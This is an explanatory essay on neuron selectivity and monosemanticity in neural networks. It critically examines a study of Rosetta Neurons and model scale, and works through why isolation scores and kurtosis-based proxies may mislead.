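# What neuron selectivity scores can show about monosemanticity and model scale

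## What it means for a neuron to isolate a feature

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. The most obvious part to examine is the neuron, a unit that produces one number for each piece of input. If every neuron responded to one recognisable property, such as French text or a striped pattern, a researcher could study a network one neuron at a time. Most neurons do not come close to this, though some do. Some researchers now argue that one group of neurons comes closer as networks grow. Testing that claim requires a definition of "closer", which is harder to apply than to write.

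### Neurons, features and superposition

Most language models, and many vision models, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (fragments of text or patches of an image) and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. When researchers talk about a transformer's neurons, they usually mean the units inside the MLP layers.

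An MLP neuron has two sets of learned weights. It takes the dot product of the incoming vector x with its input weights w_in, adds a constant b (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function σ, which pushes negative totals to zero or close to it:

activation = σ(w_in · x + b)

The layer then multiplies the neuron's output weights by its activation and adds the result to the token's vector, which later layers can use. The input weights therefore determine what activates a neuron, and the output weights determine the effect on the vector. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) examines both by recording activations over 100 million tokens and inspecting the weights directly. One of the models it studies, GPT2-medium, has 98,304 neurons, though it is small by current standards.

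A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, but the field has no definition that everyone accepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. The second counts only properties a person would understand, which is too narrow because a network that predicts protein folding may have learned chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. The third counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They write with the third definition in mind and acknowledge that it is slightly circular.

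Elhage and colleagues treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. In many such spaces, no direction is special. In an MLP layer, however, the nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions. This is some reason to expect training to align features with individual neurons.

Superposition makes it harder for a neuron to isolate a feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, uses the word for a layer of dimension n that represents many more than n features. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another slightly, which does little harm if each feature is rarely present. Elhage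 and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. If a layer responds to more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. Neurons can also be polysemantic when the layer has enough neurons for every feature. For example, two neurons can represent two features without superposition, but if each feature is spread equally over both neurons, both are polysemantic.

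### The isolation score

"Monosemantic" and "polysemantic" name the ends of a scale. A number for the scale comes from Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, the study behind the claim about model size. They model a neuron's activity, measured from its average, as a weighted sum of features plus noise. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, and they assume that features are uncorrelated with one another. The weight of feature r in the sum is its loading, W_r, and W_r² is then the variance that the feature contributes to the neuron. The isolation score sets that variance against all the rest:

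isolation of feature r = W_r² / (noise variance + sum of W_k² over every other feature k)

Where a feature appears in several neurons, they take the neuron in which this ratio is highest.

A neuron with noise variance 0.1 and loadings of 0.9 and 0.3 on two features has a score of 0.81 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 4.3, for the main feature and 0.09 / (0.1 + 0.81), or about 0.1, for the minor one. If a second neuron has the same noise but loadings of 0.67 on both features, each feature scores 0.45 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 0.8. Both neurons have a total variance of about 1, so total variance does not distinguish them. The main feature accounts for 81% of the variance in the first neuron, while each feature accounts for about 45% in the second. A feature scores above 1 exactly when it accounts for more than half of the neuron's variance, so at most one feature per neuron can score above 1.

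A neuron's isolation score can rise without the neuron dropping any feature, if its loadings grow relative to its noise. Doubling both loadings in the first neuron, to 1.8 and 0.6, while keeping the noise fixed raises the score from 4.3 to about 7.0, although the ratio between the loadings is unchanged. The score also doesn't show whether interference comes from one large feature or many small ones. If 45 features with loadings of 0.1 each replace the second feature in the 0.67 neuron, the main feature still scores about 0.8.

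The assumption that features are uncorrelated often fails for real text. For example, French text and French surnames tend to appear together. If the two features in the second neuron had a correlation of 0.5, that correlation would add another 0.45 to the neuron's variance, as much as either feature contributes alone, and the formula doesn't assign this extra variance to either feature.

### What isolation is not

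Four other properties of neurons tend to travel with isolation, and each can occur without it.

Sparse firing, the most tempting sign of isolation, does not establish it, because a neuron that responds to twenty uncommon features can be silent most of the time, just like a neuron that responds to one. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia family of language models for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security". They found many that picked out their compound almost perfectly in the test data, but these neurons proved much less selective on a much wider body of text. One neuron in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, fires on "prime factors" but also on many unrelated word sequences. If such a neuron responded equally strongly to twenty unrelated sequences, each found at one token in 10,000, it would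 be silent on 99.8% of tokens, but the isolation score of each sequence would be at most about 0.05.

A neuron can also be easy for a person to describe without isolating a feature. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. (The unit is a coordinate of the layer's output vector, not strictly an MLP neuron, but the same problem can arise with neurons.) Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs, and someone who saw only these would have called it a song-title neuron. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described events on particular dates, and among sentences from novels, they had characters pulling documents and walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases. Each description fits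 the top sentences from one dataset, but none covers everything that strongly activates the unit.

A neuron can matter to the model's output without isolating a feature. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover 512 artificial features from 64 numbers. Even the most monosemantic of these networks had roughly 64 neurons that fired for most of the features. Together, these neurons adjusted how confident the network was in its output. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found a neuron with a similar function in GPT2-medium. Its output weights hardly favour any token over another, but artificially raising its activation makes the whole prediction less certain.

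A neuron can also isolate a feature while having little effect on the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found neurons that appear to respond to French text and little else. Setting such a neuron to zero raised the loss on French text (the error in predicting the next token) by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in a model of 6.9 billion parameters. Dravid and colleagues do connect isolation with importance, theorizing that a network uses its capacity for isolation on the features that matter most. But this is a hypothesis about training, and the score does not incorporate it.

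Recurrence means that a neuron in an independently trained network fires on the same inputs. Isolating the same feature should help two neurons match, but sharing the same mixture of features would help just as much. Suppose two networks each contain the neuron with loadings of 0.67 on two unrelated features, with the same features in both networks and independent noise. The two neurons' activations then correlate at 0.90. If each network instead contains the purer neuron, with a loading of 0.9 on a shared feature and 0.3 on a feature that differs between the networks, the correlation is only 0.81.

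Whether real networks mix features in the same way is an open empirical question, and Dravid and colleagues assume that they mostly do not. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) consider a milder version as one possible explanation for the many near-duplicate neurons inside single GPT2 models. The duplicates might respond to the same common features while each also responds to its own rarer ones, though Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this effect is small.

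### Cats, dogs and the choice of features

Whether a neuron is monosemantic depends on the list of features, which we have so far taken as given. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires for both cats and dogs, which is monosemantic at the level of mammals but polysemantic at the level of species.

Run the case through the formula. Say that the neuron has a loading of 0.67 on "cat", 0.67 on "dog", and the usual noise variance of 0.1. With cats and dogs as two features, each scores 0.8. With "cat or dog" as a single feature, the interference vanishes from the denominator, and the score is 0.90 / 0.1, or 9. No activation has changed. (Even "mammal" is a generous label for a neuron that may well ignore horses.)

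The same calculation would also count a neuron that fires for cats and cars as isolating a feature. Ruling this out requires deciding, before computing the score, that cats and dogs belong together and cats and cars do not. Nearly everyone would agree in that case, but the decision is harder for real neurons. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete. Most of the ones they found were better described as neurons for whole sports, since they fired on any word related to the game, though the hockey neuron seemed to represent Canada instead.

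How finely neurons divide features may also change with model size, which matters a good deal for claims about scale. A small model might use one neuron for text in capital letters. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) suggest that a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and people shouting on the internet. A researcher who tests for "capital letters" in both models would then find the feature less cleanly isolated in the larger one, since no single neuron covers it, while a researcher who tests for the three narrower features would find them more cleanly isolated there.

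Defining a feature as whatever has its own neuron in a sufficiently large network doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes a finding that larger networks have purer neurons partly true by definition.

### Why researchers use stand-ins

Computing the isolation score requires the list of features, the value of every feature on every input, and the loading of each feature on the neuron. Jermyn and colleagues had the equivalent of this information because they had made the features themselves. They could switch on one feature at a time and record how each neuron responded. Their own measure of purity divides a neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features, and they generally count a neuron as monosemantic if it scores above 0.999. If responses equalled loadings, the two worked examples would score 0.75 and 0.5.

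Nobody can prove that a neuron in a language model trained on ordinary text responds to only one feature. The French neurons are among the clearest cases in the literature, but Gurnee and colleagues (2023) do not call them proven. A proof would first require deciding what counts as French, because such a neuron also fires on French names in English sentences. It would then require searching billions of tokens for rare features that also activate the neuron.

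Such rare features would barely change the isolation score. At equal strength, a feature found at one token in a hundred contributes about ten thousand times as much variance as one found at one token in a million. So a neuron could score very well at isolating French and still not be monosemantic under a strict definition that allows exactly one feature. A different corpus would change these frequencies and therefore the score.

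Researchers can name a feature in advance and still be unable to tell whether a neuron responds to only one feature. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found a neuron that identified the titles of research papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). But when they counted the neuron's firings, less than half were on paper titles, and the rest were on section headings. The neuron may respond to two separate features or to one broader feature that covers all headings. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes efforts to recover the features by dictionary learning, which breaks activations down into candidate features, but the result is an estimate, and there is no known set of true features to check it against.

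Researchers therefore use measurable stand-ins for isolation, which can be called selectivity scores. For language models, Dravid and colleagues use a statistic of how a neuron's output weights align with the vocabulary. For vision models, they show an AI judge the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether a single visual feature explains them. They describe both scores as proxies, suitable for comparing groups of neurons but not for determining what any one neuron means. They mainly compare models of different sizes, but much besides isolation changes as a model grows, so a higher score in a larger model may not mean that its neurons isolate features better.

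## The study that found selectivity diverging with model size

The claim that larger models contain purer neurons comes from Dravid and colleagues at UC Berkeley and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. In June 2026 they reported that neurons divide into two populations as models grow. A minority of neurons recurs across independently trained models, and this minority scores higher on selectivity in larger models. The scores of the remaining neurons stay low or fall. Dravid and colleagues call this divergence the Neuron Polarization Effect. Most of their controls test how many neurons recur, and far fewer test how selective those neurons are.

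### Finding the same neuron in two models

The recurring neurons are named after an earlier paper, *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), in which Dravid, Gandelsman, Efros and Shocher found units common to eight vision models with different architectures and training objectives. A neuron is a Rosetta Neuron if it and a neuron in an independently trained model are each other's closest match in activity.

To find matching neurons in two models, Dravid and colleagues run both models on the same inputs and record every MLP neuron's activation at every position. Two language models often split the same text into different tokens, so the researchers divide the text only where both models have a token boundary and average each neuron's activation within each piece. For vision models, they resample the activations onto a common grid. They then compute the Pearson correlation between each neuron in one model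 and each neuron in the other. This correlation doesn't depend on the average level or scale of a neuron's activations, so two neurons match well if their activations rise and fall on the same inputs.

The last step keeps only mutual nearest neighbours. Suppose neuron A's closest match in the other model is neuron B, with a correlation of 0.80. If neuron C, in the same model as A, correlates with B at 0.85, then B pairs with C and A has no partner. A then counts as non-Rosetta, even though it may be nearly as pure as C. Rosetta status also depends on the partner model, since a neuron with no counterpart in one model may have one in another.

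The language models come from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) and range from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Dravid and colleagues pair models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B with OPT-6.7B, and match them on 10 million tokens of text. In vision, they pair an image-recognition model from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 or Pixio family with a diffusion model, which generates images. The vision models range from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Because a diffusion model has activations only while it generates an image, they match each pair on 50,000 images that the diffusion model produces. To check whether generated images favour unusual neurons, they also match two recognition models on real and on generated images. The generated images yield about 93% as many matches as the real ones, and the overlap between the two sets of matches is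 roughly 0.8.

### More recurring neurons, but a smaller share

Dravid and colleagues fit the number of matches with a power law:

number of Rosetta Neurons = c · (number of neurons)^α

The exponent α is between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both language and vision. The language models range from about 40 thousand to 2 million neurons, a fiftyfold increase. Over that range, the number of Rosetta Neurons would grow by a factor of 7 if α were 0.5 and by a factor of 15 if it were 0.7. Their share of all neurons would therefore fall to between a seventh and a third of what it was in the smallest models.

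The fits are close, with R² around 0.99, but each line is fitted to only three to six model sizes, and a quantity that rises steadily will often look straight on logarithmic axes with so few points. The agreement of the exponents across so many pairs of families is more reassuring. The exponents also stay in a narrow range under a looser matching rule, which accepts two neurons if each is among the other's closest few.

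As Pythia models get larger, their Rosetta Neurons change in what activates them as well as in number. For each Rosetta Neuron, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activate it most and recorded the type of document each came from. In larger models, more of these passages are computer code and mathematics, relative to how common such text is in the corpus, and fewer are general prose and conversation. Random samples of 1,000 non-Rosetta neurons show no comparable shift. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of data and the same number of tokens, so the shift is not due to larger models seeing more code.

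### The selectivity results

For language models, the selectivity score is vocabulary kurtosis. Dravid and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and each token's output vector, which the model uses to score that token as a candidate for the next word. The neuron's vocabulary kurtosis is the excess kurtosis of these tens of thousands of similarities. Excess kurtosis is the fourth standardized moment minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian distribution and large when a few extreme values dominate, so a neuron scores high if it strongly promotes a handful of tokens and hardly affects the rest.

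In Pythia, the mean vocabulary kurtosis of Rosetta Neurons rises with model size, while the mean for the other neurons falls and stays near zero. The Rosetta mean also rises in OPT and Qwen2.5, and the mean for the other neurons stays near zero.

Vision models have no vocabulary, so the score for them is a judged monosemanticity rate, the share of neurons that an AI judge calls monosemantic. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, sees the 20 images that most activate each neuron. For each OpenCLIP model, Dravid and colleagues have it judge five sets of 100 Rosetta Neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons. The rate rises with model size among Rosetta Neurons and falls among the others. The same divergence appears in DINOv2 and in the diffusion models.

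Selectivity changes with model size in both groups in vision, but in language nearly all the change is in the Rosetta group, because the other group starts close to zero and has little room to fall.

### Why a network might make some neurons purer

Dravid and colleagues also theorize that this happens because a network has a limited capacity for isolating features, and training uses that capacity where it reduces the loss most.

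They start by ranking features from most to least important. The importance of the feature at rank r falls as a power of its rank:

importance of feature r = C · r^(−β), with β greater than 1

If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. The theory also assumes that a network stays in superposition no matter how large it grows.

Isolating a feature brings a benefit equal to its importance times log(1 + s), where s is the isolation score. The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy reading of the feature. If the feature and the noise are both Gaussian, a reading with isolation s cuts the uncertainty about the feature, measured as variance, from 1 to 1 / (1 + s), and the gain in predictive accuracy is proportional to log(1 + s). The benefit therefore grows more slowly as s rises. Raising s from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, but raising it from 10 to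 11 adds only 0.09.

In a network with N neurons, the isolation scores of all features can sum to at most κN, where κ is a constant. This limit follows from assuming that the total variance of the activations grows no faster than the number of neurons, and that every neuron has a noise floor that does not shrink as the network grows.

To make the best use of the budget, the network should equalise the marginal benefit, which is importance divided by (1 + s), across all the features it isolates at all. That gives

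s = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for features ranked above the cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest

The cutoff r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). In the theory, a feature is a Rosetta Neuron if its isolation exceeds a fixed threshold greater than 1, so the number of Rosetta Neurons also grows as N^(1/β). The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between 2 and about 1.4. The count alone is a weak test of the theory, because Dravid and colleagues do not measure β separately and any exponent between 0 and 1 can be fitted by choosing some β above 1.

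The table below works through two networks with β = 2, κ = 1 and a threshold of 3.

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rosetta Neurons | 39 | 390 |
| Share of all neurons | 0.39% | 0.039% |
| Isolation of the tenth feature | 61 | 6,088 |
| Mean isolation of Rosetta Neurons | 255 | 2,563 |
| Median isolation of Rosetta Neurons | 14 | 15 |
| Rosetta Neurons with isolation above 10 | 59% | 60% |
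| Mean isolation left for each other neuron | 0.0039 | 0.00039 |

In the predicted polarization, a network with a hundred times as many neurons has ten times as many Rosetta Neurons, and their mean isolation is ten times higher. The mean isolation of the other neurons falls to a tenth.

The median hardly changes, however, because although each feature becomes purer as the network grows, new features keep crossing the threshold with low isolation. The mean rises because of a few features at the top of the ranking, the first of which takes about 60% of the budget in both networks.

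This matters for the vision result because the judged monosemanticity rate is the share of neurons judged monosemantic, not their mean isolation. If the judge counted every neuron with isolation above 10 as monosemantic, the rate among Rosetta Neurons would be 59% in the smaller network and 60% in the larger. Any other fixed cutoff above the threshold would also give nearly the same rate in both networks. So the theory explains why the rate should fall among the other neurons, but in this form it does not explain why the rate rises among Rosetta Neurons. It could explain the rise if matching became stricter in larger models, which is possible because mutual nearest-neighbour matching need not act like a fixed threshold.

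The predicted purity also depends on the noise floor. A feature's isolation cannot exceed the variance it contributes to its neuron divided by the noise variance. If the noise stays fixed, isolation in the theory's purest neurons can rise without limit only if the feature's contribution does too. Removing other features from those neurons would not be enough. Measuring how the variance of individual Rosetta Neurons changes with model size would test this without a selectivity score.

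Other theories give different conditions for monosemantic neurons. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that each neuron in an idealised classifier encodes exactly one underlying variable if neurons and variables are equal in number, activations cannot be negative, and training favours low activity. This result does not cover the networks that Dravid and colleagues consider, where features always outnumber neurons.

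### What the simulation tests

Dravid and colleagues checked their reasoning in a simulation. They used their theory to compute each feature's isolation, then built pairs of artificial networks whose neurons had that isolation. Both networks in a pair received the same feature values, but each had its own random interference and noise. The networks had between 1,024 and 131,072 neurons, and β took six values from 1.5 to 3. When they ran their matching procedure on these pairs, the number of matches and the mean isolation of the matched neurons rose, while the mean isolation of the other neurons fell, all at close to the predicted rates.

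The simulation is useful evidence that the matching procedure can pick out well-isolated features. In the theory, if two neurons each isolate the same feature with score s and their interference is unrelated, their correlation is s / (1 + s), so a score of 3 gives a correlation of 0.75. Under that condition, ranking the simulated neurons by correlation recovers roughly the right ones. But the simulation assumes both the unrelated interference and the isolation scores, so it cannot show that training produces either.

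The simulation also tests neither selectivity score. It tracks isolation directly, which nobody can do in a real language model. Vocabulary kurtosis can't be calculated because the simulated neurons have no output weights and there is no vocabulary, and there are no images for a judge to inspect. The kurtosis of the neurons' activations would also be uninformative, because the simulated features and noise are Gaussian. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so its excess kurtosis is zero whether one feature accounts for 99% of its variance or 1%.

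### Checks on the number of matches

A larger network offers more candidates for matching, so the number of matches might grow for that reason alone. Dravid and colleagues address this with two null tests. In one, they apply the procedure to untrained networks with random weights and find very few matches and no systematic growth with size. In the other, they keep the trained networks but shuffle the input positions of one model before computing correlations, so that its activation on one word is paired with the other model's activation on an unrelated word. Each neuron keeps the same distribution of activations, but the number of matches drops to roughly 20 to 100, again with no systematic growth.

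These tests are strong evidence that the growing number of Rosetta Neurons reflects something the models learned about their inputs. They don't show whether the matched neurons become purer, because the number of matches in untrained networks and under shuffling would be the same even if vocabulary kurtosis rose with size for a reason unrelated to isolation, such as the greater width of larger models.

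The non-Rosetta group is the nearest thing to a control for the selectivity scores. If something about larger models added a fixed amount to every neuron's kurtosis, both groups' means would rise. The non-Rosetta mean does not, which rules out that kind of artefact but is much weaker evidence against a factor that multiplies kurtosis. If such a factor tripled every score, a Rosetta mean of 5 would become 15, while a non-Rosetta mean of 0.02 would become 0.06, which would still look like zero on the same plot.

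### A neuron that finds JavaScript

One experiment measures selectivity against known labels. CodeSearchNet is a collection of functions in six programming languages, and JavaScript makes up about 6% of its training text. Dravid and colleagues used a different body of text to choose one Rosetta Neuron in Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to JavaScript. They then ranked the functions in CodeSearchNet by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had as much text as the JavaScript portion contains.

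The Rosetta neuron's selection matched the true JavaScript functions with an F1 score of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer, whose strongest examples had also looked like JavaScript, scored 0.09, and a random selection scored 0.06. Some of the functions the non-Rosetta neuron retrieved were in PHP, another common web language. Dravid and colleagues also trained GPT2-1.5B further on each selection, and the Rosetta selection worked almost as well as the genuine JavaScript data. Test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.02 for the Rosetta selection, 3.01 for the genuine data and 3.59 for the random selection.

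This is impressive for a single neuron, and it shows that a neuron's strongest examples can be misleading, since two neurons with the same apparent meaning performed so differently. But it can't show that neurons become more selective as models grow, because the experiment tested only one model. A JavaScript neuron in Pythia-410M might have done equally well. The neuron is also not typical, because it was selected for having the highest average activation on its top examples among the Rosetta Neurons labelled as JavaScript.

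The result also does not establish isolation in the one model it covers. Every alternative in CodeSearchNet is a function in another programming language, so the neuron could also respond to some other kind of text and still score 0.98. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found a similar neuron that identified paper titles well but fired more often on section headings.

### The exception, and how far the claim reaches

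DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is an exception. When Dravid and colleagues matched it with diffusion models, the number of Rosetta Neurons did not rise consistently with model size, so size alone does not guarantee more matches. The training objective may matter too. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that pushes the model's intermediate representations to resemble those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged among neurons, but they have not tested that explanation.

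Dravid and colleagues offer their scores only as proxies for relative trends in groups of neurons, and they leave a more principled definition of monosemanticity to future work. This caveat limits what we can conclude about a particular neuron from its score, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing small and large models. That comparison is also a relative trend, and it is misleading if the relationship between the scores and monosemanticity changes with model size.

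### The inference in four premises

Concluding from the measured scores that Rosetta Neurons isolate features better in larger models, in both language and vision, requires four premises.

1. Within a single model, a neuron's selectivity score rises with its isolation.
2. Neurons with equal isolation earn equal scores in models of every size.
3. The groups of neurons compared at different sizes differ only in isolation.
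4. The language score and the vision score measure the same property.

Interpreting the gap between Rosetta and non-Rosetta neurons inside one model depends mainly on how well the score tracks isolation within that model. Interpreting a trend across model sizes also requires a given score to reflect the same degree of isolation in every model. A score can rank neurons correctly within each model without meeting that requirement.

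If a selectivity score drifted upward with model size, it would produce a spurious trend across models, and comparisons within each model would not reveal the drift. Similarly, a thermometer whose readings rise by a degree each year would still identify the warmest room in a house on any given day, but it would show the whole house warming over the years even if nothing had changed.

Even if the score doesn't drift with model size, it could mislead if the groups change. In larger models, the Rosetta group makes up a smaller share of neurons and responds more to code and mathematics, so its members differ in ways other than purity. In the vision comparison, the partner models come from one diffusion family at the three smaller sizes and from two other families at the larger ones. Each partner generates the images for its own pair, so the judged images also come from different sources as size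 increases. Any of these changes might raise or lower the scores.

The claim that language and vision show the same effect is even harder to support, because the two were measured differently. Vocabulary kurtosis is calculated from a neuron's output weights and describes which tokens the neuron promotes, while the judge's verdict is based on the neuron's activations and describes which images activate it. A neuron could respond to many unrelated phrases that all tend to precede the same word, so its output would look selective but its responses would not.

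A neuron's input weights are an imperfect guide to what activates it, even though they directly determine its responses. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial data from 25 known clusters. They called a neuron specialized if its input weights pointed almost entirely along the directions associated with one cluster, then measured how much of its activation energy (its mean squared activation) came from that cluster. In networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, 66% of the specialized neurons got more than half of their activation energy from their own cluster. With GELU, a smoother nonlinearity, only 46% did, although a far larger share of the active neurons had specialized weights. Abedsoltan and colleagues did not examine Rosetta Neurons, output weights or the effect of model size, but they could check each neuron against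 known clusters, and neurons with selective weights often had mixed responses.

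## Kurtosis of a neuron's activations

A neuron's weights can look more selective than its responses are, which is a reason to compute a score from the responses instead. The simplest such score is activation kurtosis, which needs no labels or judge, only a record of how strongly the neuron fired on each of many inputs. Vocabulary kurtosis is the same statistic applied to the neuron's output weights. The first premise, that a neuron's score rises with its isolation, is easier to test with activation kurtosis because isolation also describes activity and simple algebra connects the two.

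activation kurtosis = average of ((activation − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A neuron that outputs 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Each output of 1 is almost ten standard deviations above the mean, which adds about 9,800 to the total when raised to the fourth power. Each output of 0 adds about 0.0001. The average over all inputs is 98, and subtracting 3 gives an activation kurtosis of 95, nearly all of it from the active 1%.

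### Why mixing should lower the score

A neuron that isolates a rare feature is quiet most of the time and occasionally very active, which gives its activations high kurtosis. Mixing many features should lower the kurtosis. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities is close to Gaussian if their variances are finite and none dominates, and a Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of zero. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) similarly take the high kurtosis of GPT2's recurring neurons as a hint of monosemanticity.

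To find the size of the effect, start from the same weighted sum of features as the isolation score, with loadings W_k. This time the features must be independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Raise the sum to the fourth power and average it. Any term in which some feature appears exactly once averages to zero, which leaves

average of activity⁴ = sum of W_k⁴ · (kurtosis_k + 3) + 3 · sum of W_j² · W_k² over all ordered pairs of different features

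The parts multiplied by 3 add up to three times the squared variance. Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 removes them:

activation kurtosis = sum of W_k⁴ · kurtosis_k / (sum of W_k²)²

Gaussian noise acts like an extra feature with zero excess kurtosis, so it adds only to the denominator. If a neuron mixes m features with equal loadings and equal kurtosis, its score is 1/m of the score of a neuron that responds to only one of them.

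The formula supports the premise as long as the features are alike. Recall the two neurons with noise variance 0.1, one with loadings of 0.9 and 0.3 and the other with 0.67 on both features. If every feature is on for 1% of inputs, the first neuron scores 63 and the second 38, which is the right order. (These figures, like the other worked examples below, are calculations for idealised neurons and not measurements from a model.)

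Even in this favourable case, the score cannot exceed the kurtosis of the neuron's main feature. If a neuron has isolation s for that feature and everything else in it is Gaussian, its activation kurtosis is the feature's own kurtosis multiplied by (s / (1 + s))². The multiplier is 0.25 at an isolation of 1 and 0.81 at 9, so purifying a neuron beyond 9 could raise its score by at most about a quarter. The tenfold rise in mean isolation in the capacity theory's worked example, from 255 to 2,563, would add less than 1%. If the activation kurtosis of fairly pure neurons doubles with model size, the increase must come from something other than purity.

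### Rare features raise the score

The likeliest source is how often the features occur. A feature that is either on or off, and is on with probability p, has

excess kurtosis = (1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

When p is small, this is close to 1/p. A pure neuron for a feature present on 10% of inputs scores about 5. An equal mixture of two unrelated features, each present on 0.1% of inputs, scores 497.5, almost a hundred times as high. A neuron would have to mix about 195 such features equally for its score to fall to the pure neuron's level.

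In this on-off model, the score depends almost entirely on how often a neuron fires. The neuron that responds equally to twenty unrelated word sequences, each found at one token in 10,000, scores 500. A neuron that responds to one feature found at one token in 500 fires equally often and scores 495. Activation kurtosis therefore mostly measures how sparsely a neuron fires, which does not establish isolation.

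A neuron for a rarer feature can fairly be called more selective, since it responds to fewer inputs, and a trend towards narrower neurons would be interesting in its own right. But selectivity in this sense is different from purity, and a neuron for chess notation need not be any purer than a neuron for French text just because chess notation is rarer.

For common features, mixed neurons can have higher kurtosis than pure ones, reversing the usual order. A feature present on half of all inputs has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. An equal mixture of two such features scores −1, and larger mixtures score closer to zero. The excess kurtosis of a single feature changes sign when the feature is present on about 21% of inputs.

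One good reason to expect rarer features in larger models is the theory that Dravid and colleagues propose. They reason that rarer patterns rank lower among features, so a growing network should develop recognisable neurons for them later. In the worked example with β = 2, median isolation was almost the same in both networks, but the larger network has a hundred times as many neurons, and its median Rosetta feature ranks ten times lower and is a hundred times less important. If frequency fell in proportion to importance, that feature would also be about a hundred times rarer, and the median activation kurtosis would rise about a hundredfold with almost no change in median purity. Frequency may fall more slowly, because importance also depends on how predictive and how relevant a feature is, but even a tenfold drop would affect kurtosis far more than isolation would.

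The documents that activate Rosetta Neurons support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Dravid and colleagues found the shift towards code and mathematics in both Pythia and Qwen2.5. In the text they used, code makes up about 12% of tokens, mathematics 3% and general prose 34%. A neuron that was on for all of one category and off for everything else would score 3.5 for code, 27 for mathematics and −1.6 for general prose. Moving neurons from prose to mathematics would therefore raise the average even if every neuron were perfectly pure. But conversational text is also rare, at 4% of tokens, and its share of the activating documents falls in larger models, which would lower the average. Real neurons also tend to respond to something narrower than a whole category, so their scores depend on how often that narrower thing occurs.

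### When pure and mixed neurons score the same

The opposite failure occurs when features are not rare events. If every feature has a Gaussian distribution, as in the simulation by Dravid and colleagues, each kurtosis in the numerator of the mixing formula is zero, and so is the neuron's score. A pure neuron can even score below a mixed one. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found neurons in GPT2 whose activation depends on a token's position in the text. If such a neuron's activation rose linearly with position, and all positions were equally common, its excess kurtosis would be −1.2. Adding Gaussian interference would raise it toward zero.

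*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a study of neurons in a Llama language model, offers some evidence that graded responses are common. Among the neurons that respond most strongly to particular concepts, many of which are polysemantic, it finds that activations for each concept are roughly Gaussian, with limited overlap between the distributions for different concepts. The reported kurtosis is 3.93 on film reviews and 3.99 on encyclopedia entries. If these values follow the convention in which a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, the excess is only about 1.

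When a neuron's activations form separate humps, their kurtosis also depends on how common each concept is in the inputs. For example, the activations might form two Gaussian humps, one for each of two concepts, with centres four standard deviations apart. If the two concepts are equally common, the excess kurtosis is −1.3. If one of them makes up only 1% of the inputs, it is 1.8, even though the neuron responds to each concept in exactly the same way as before.

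### The effect of the threshold

Kurtosis also depends on whether a researcher records activity before or after the nonlinearity. If a neuron sums thousands of weak, unrelated features, its total input is almost exactly Gaussian. Its excess kurtosis before the nonlinearity is therefore close to zero, as it should be for a neuron that mixes so many features. A ReLU then sets negative totals to zero, which raises the excess kurtosis to 2.4 with no bias, 20 with a bias that lowers the total by one standard deviation, and 189 with a bias that lowers it by two.

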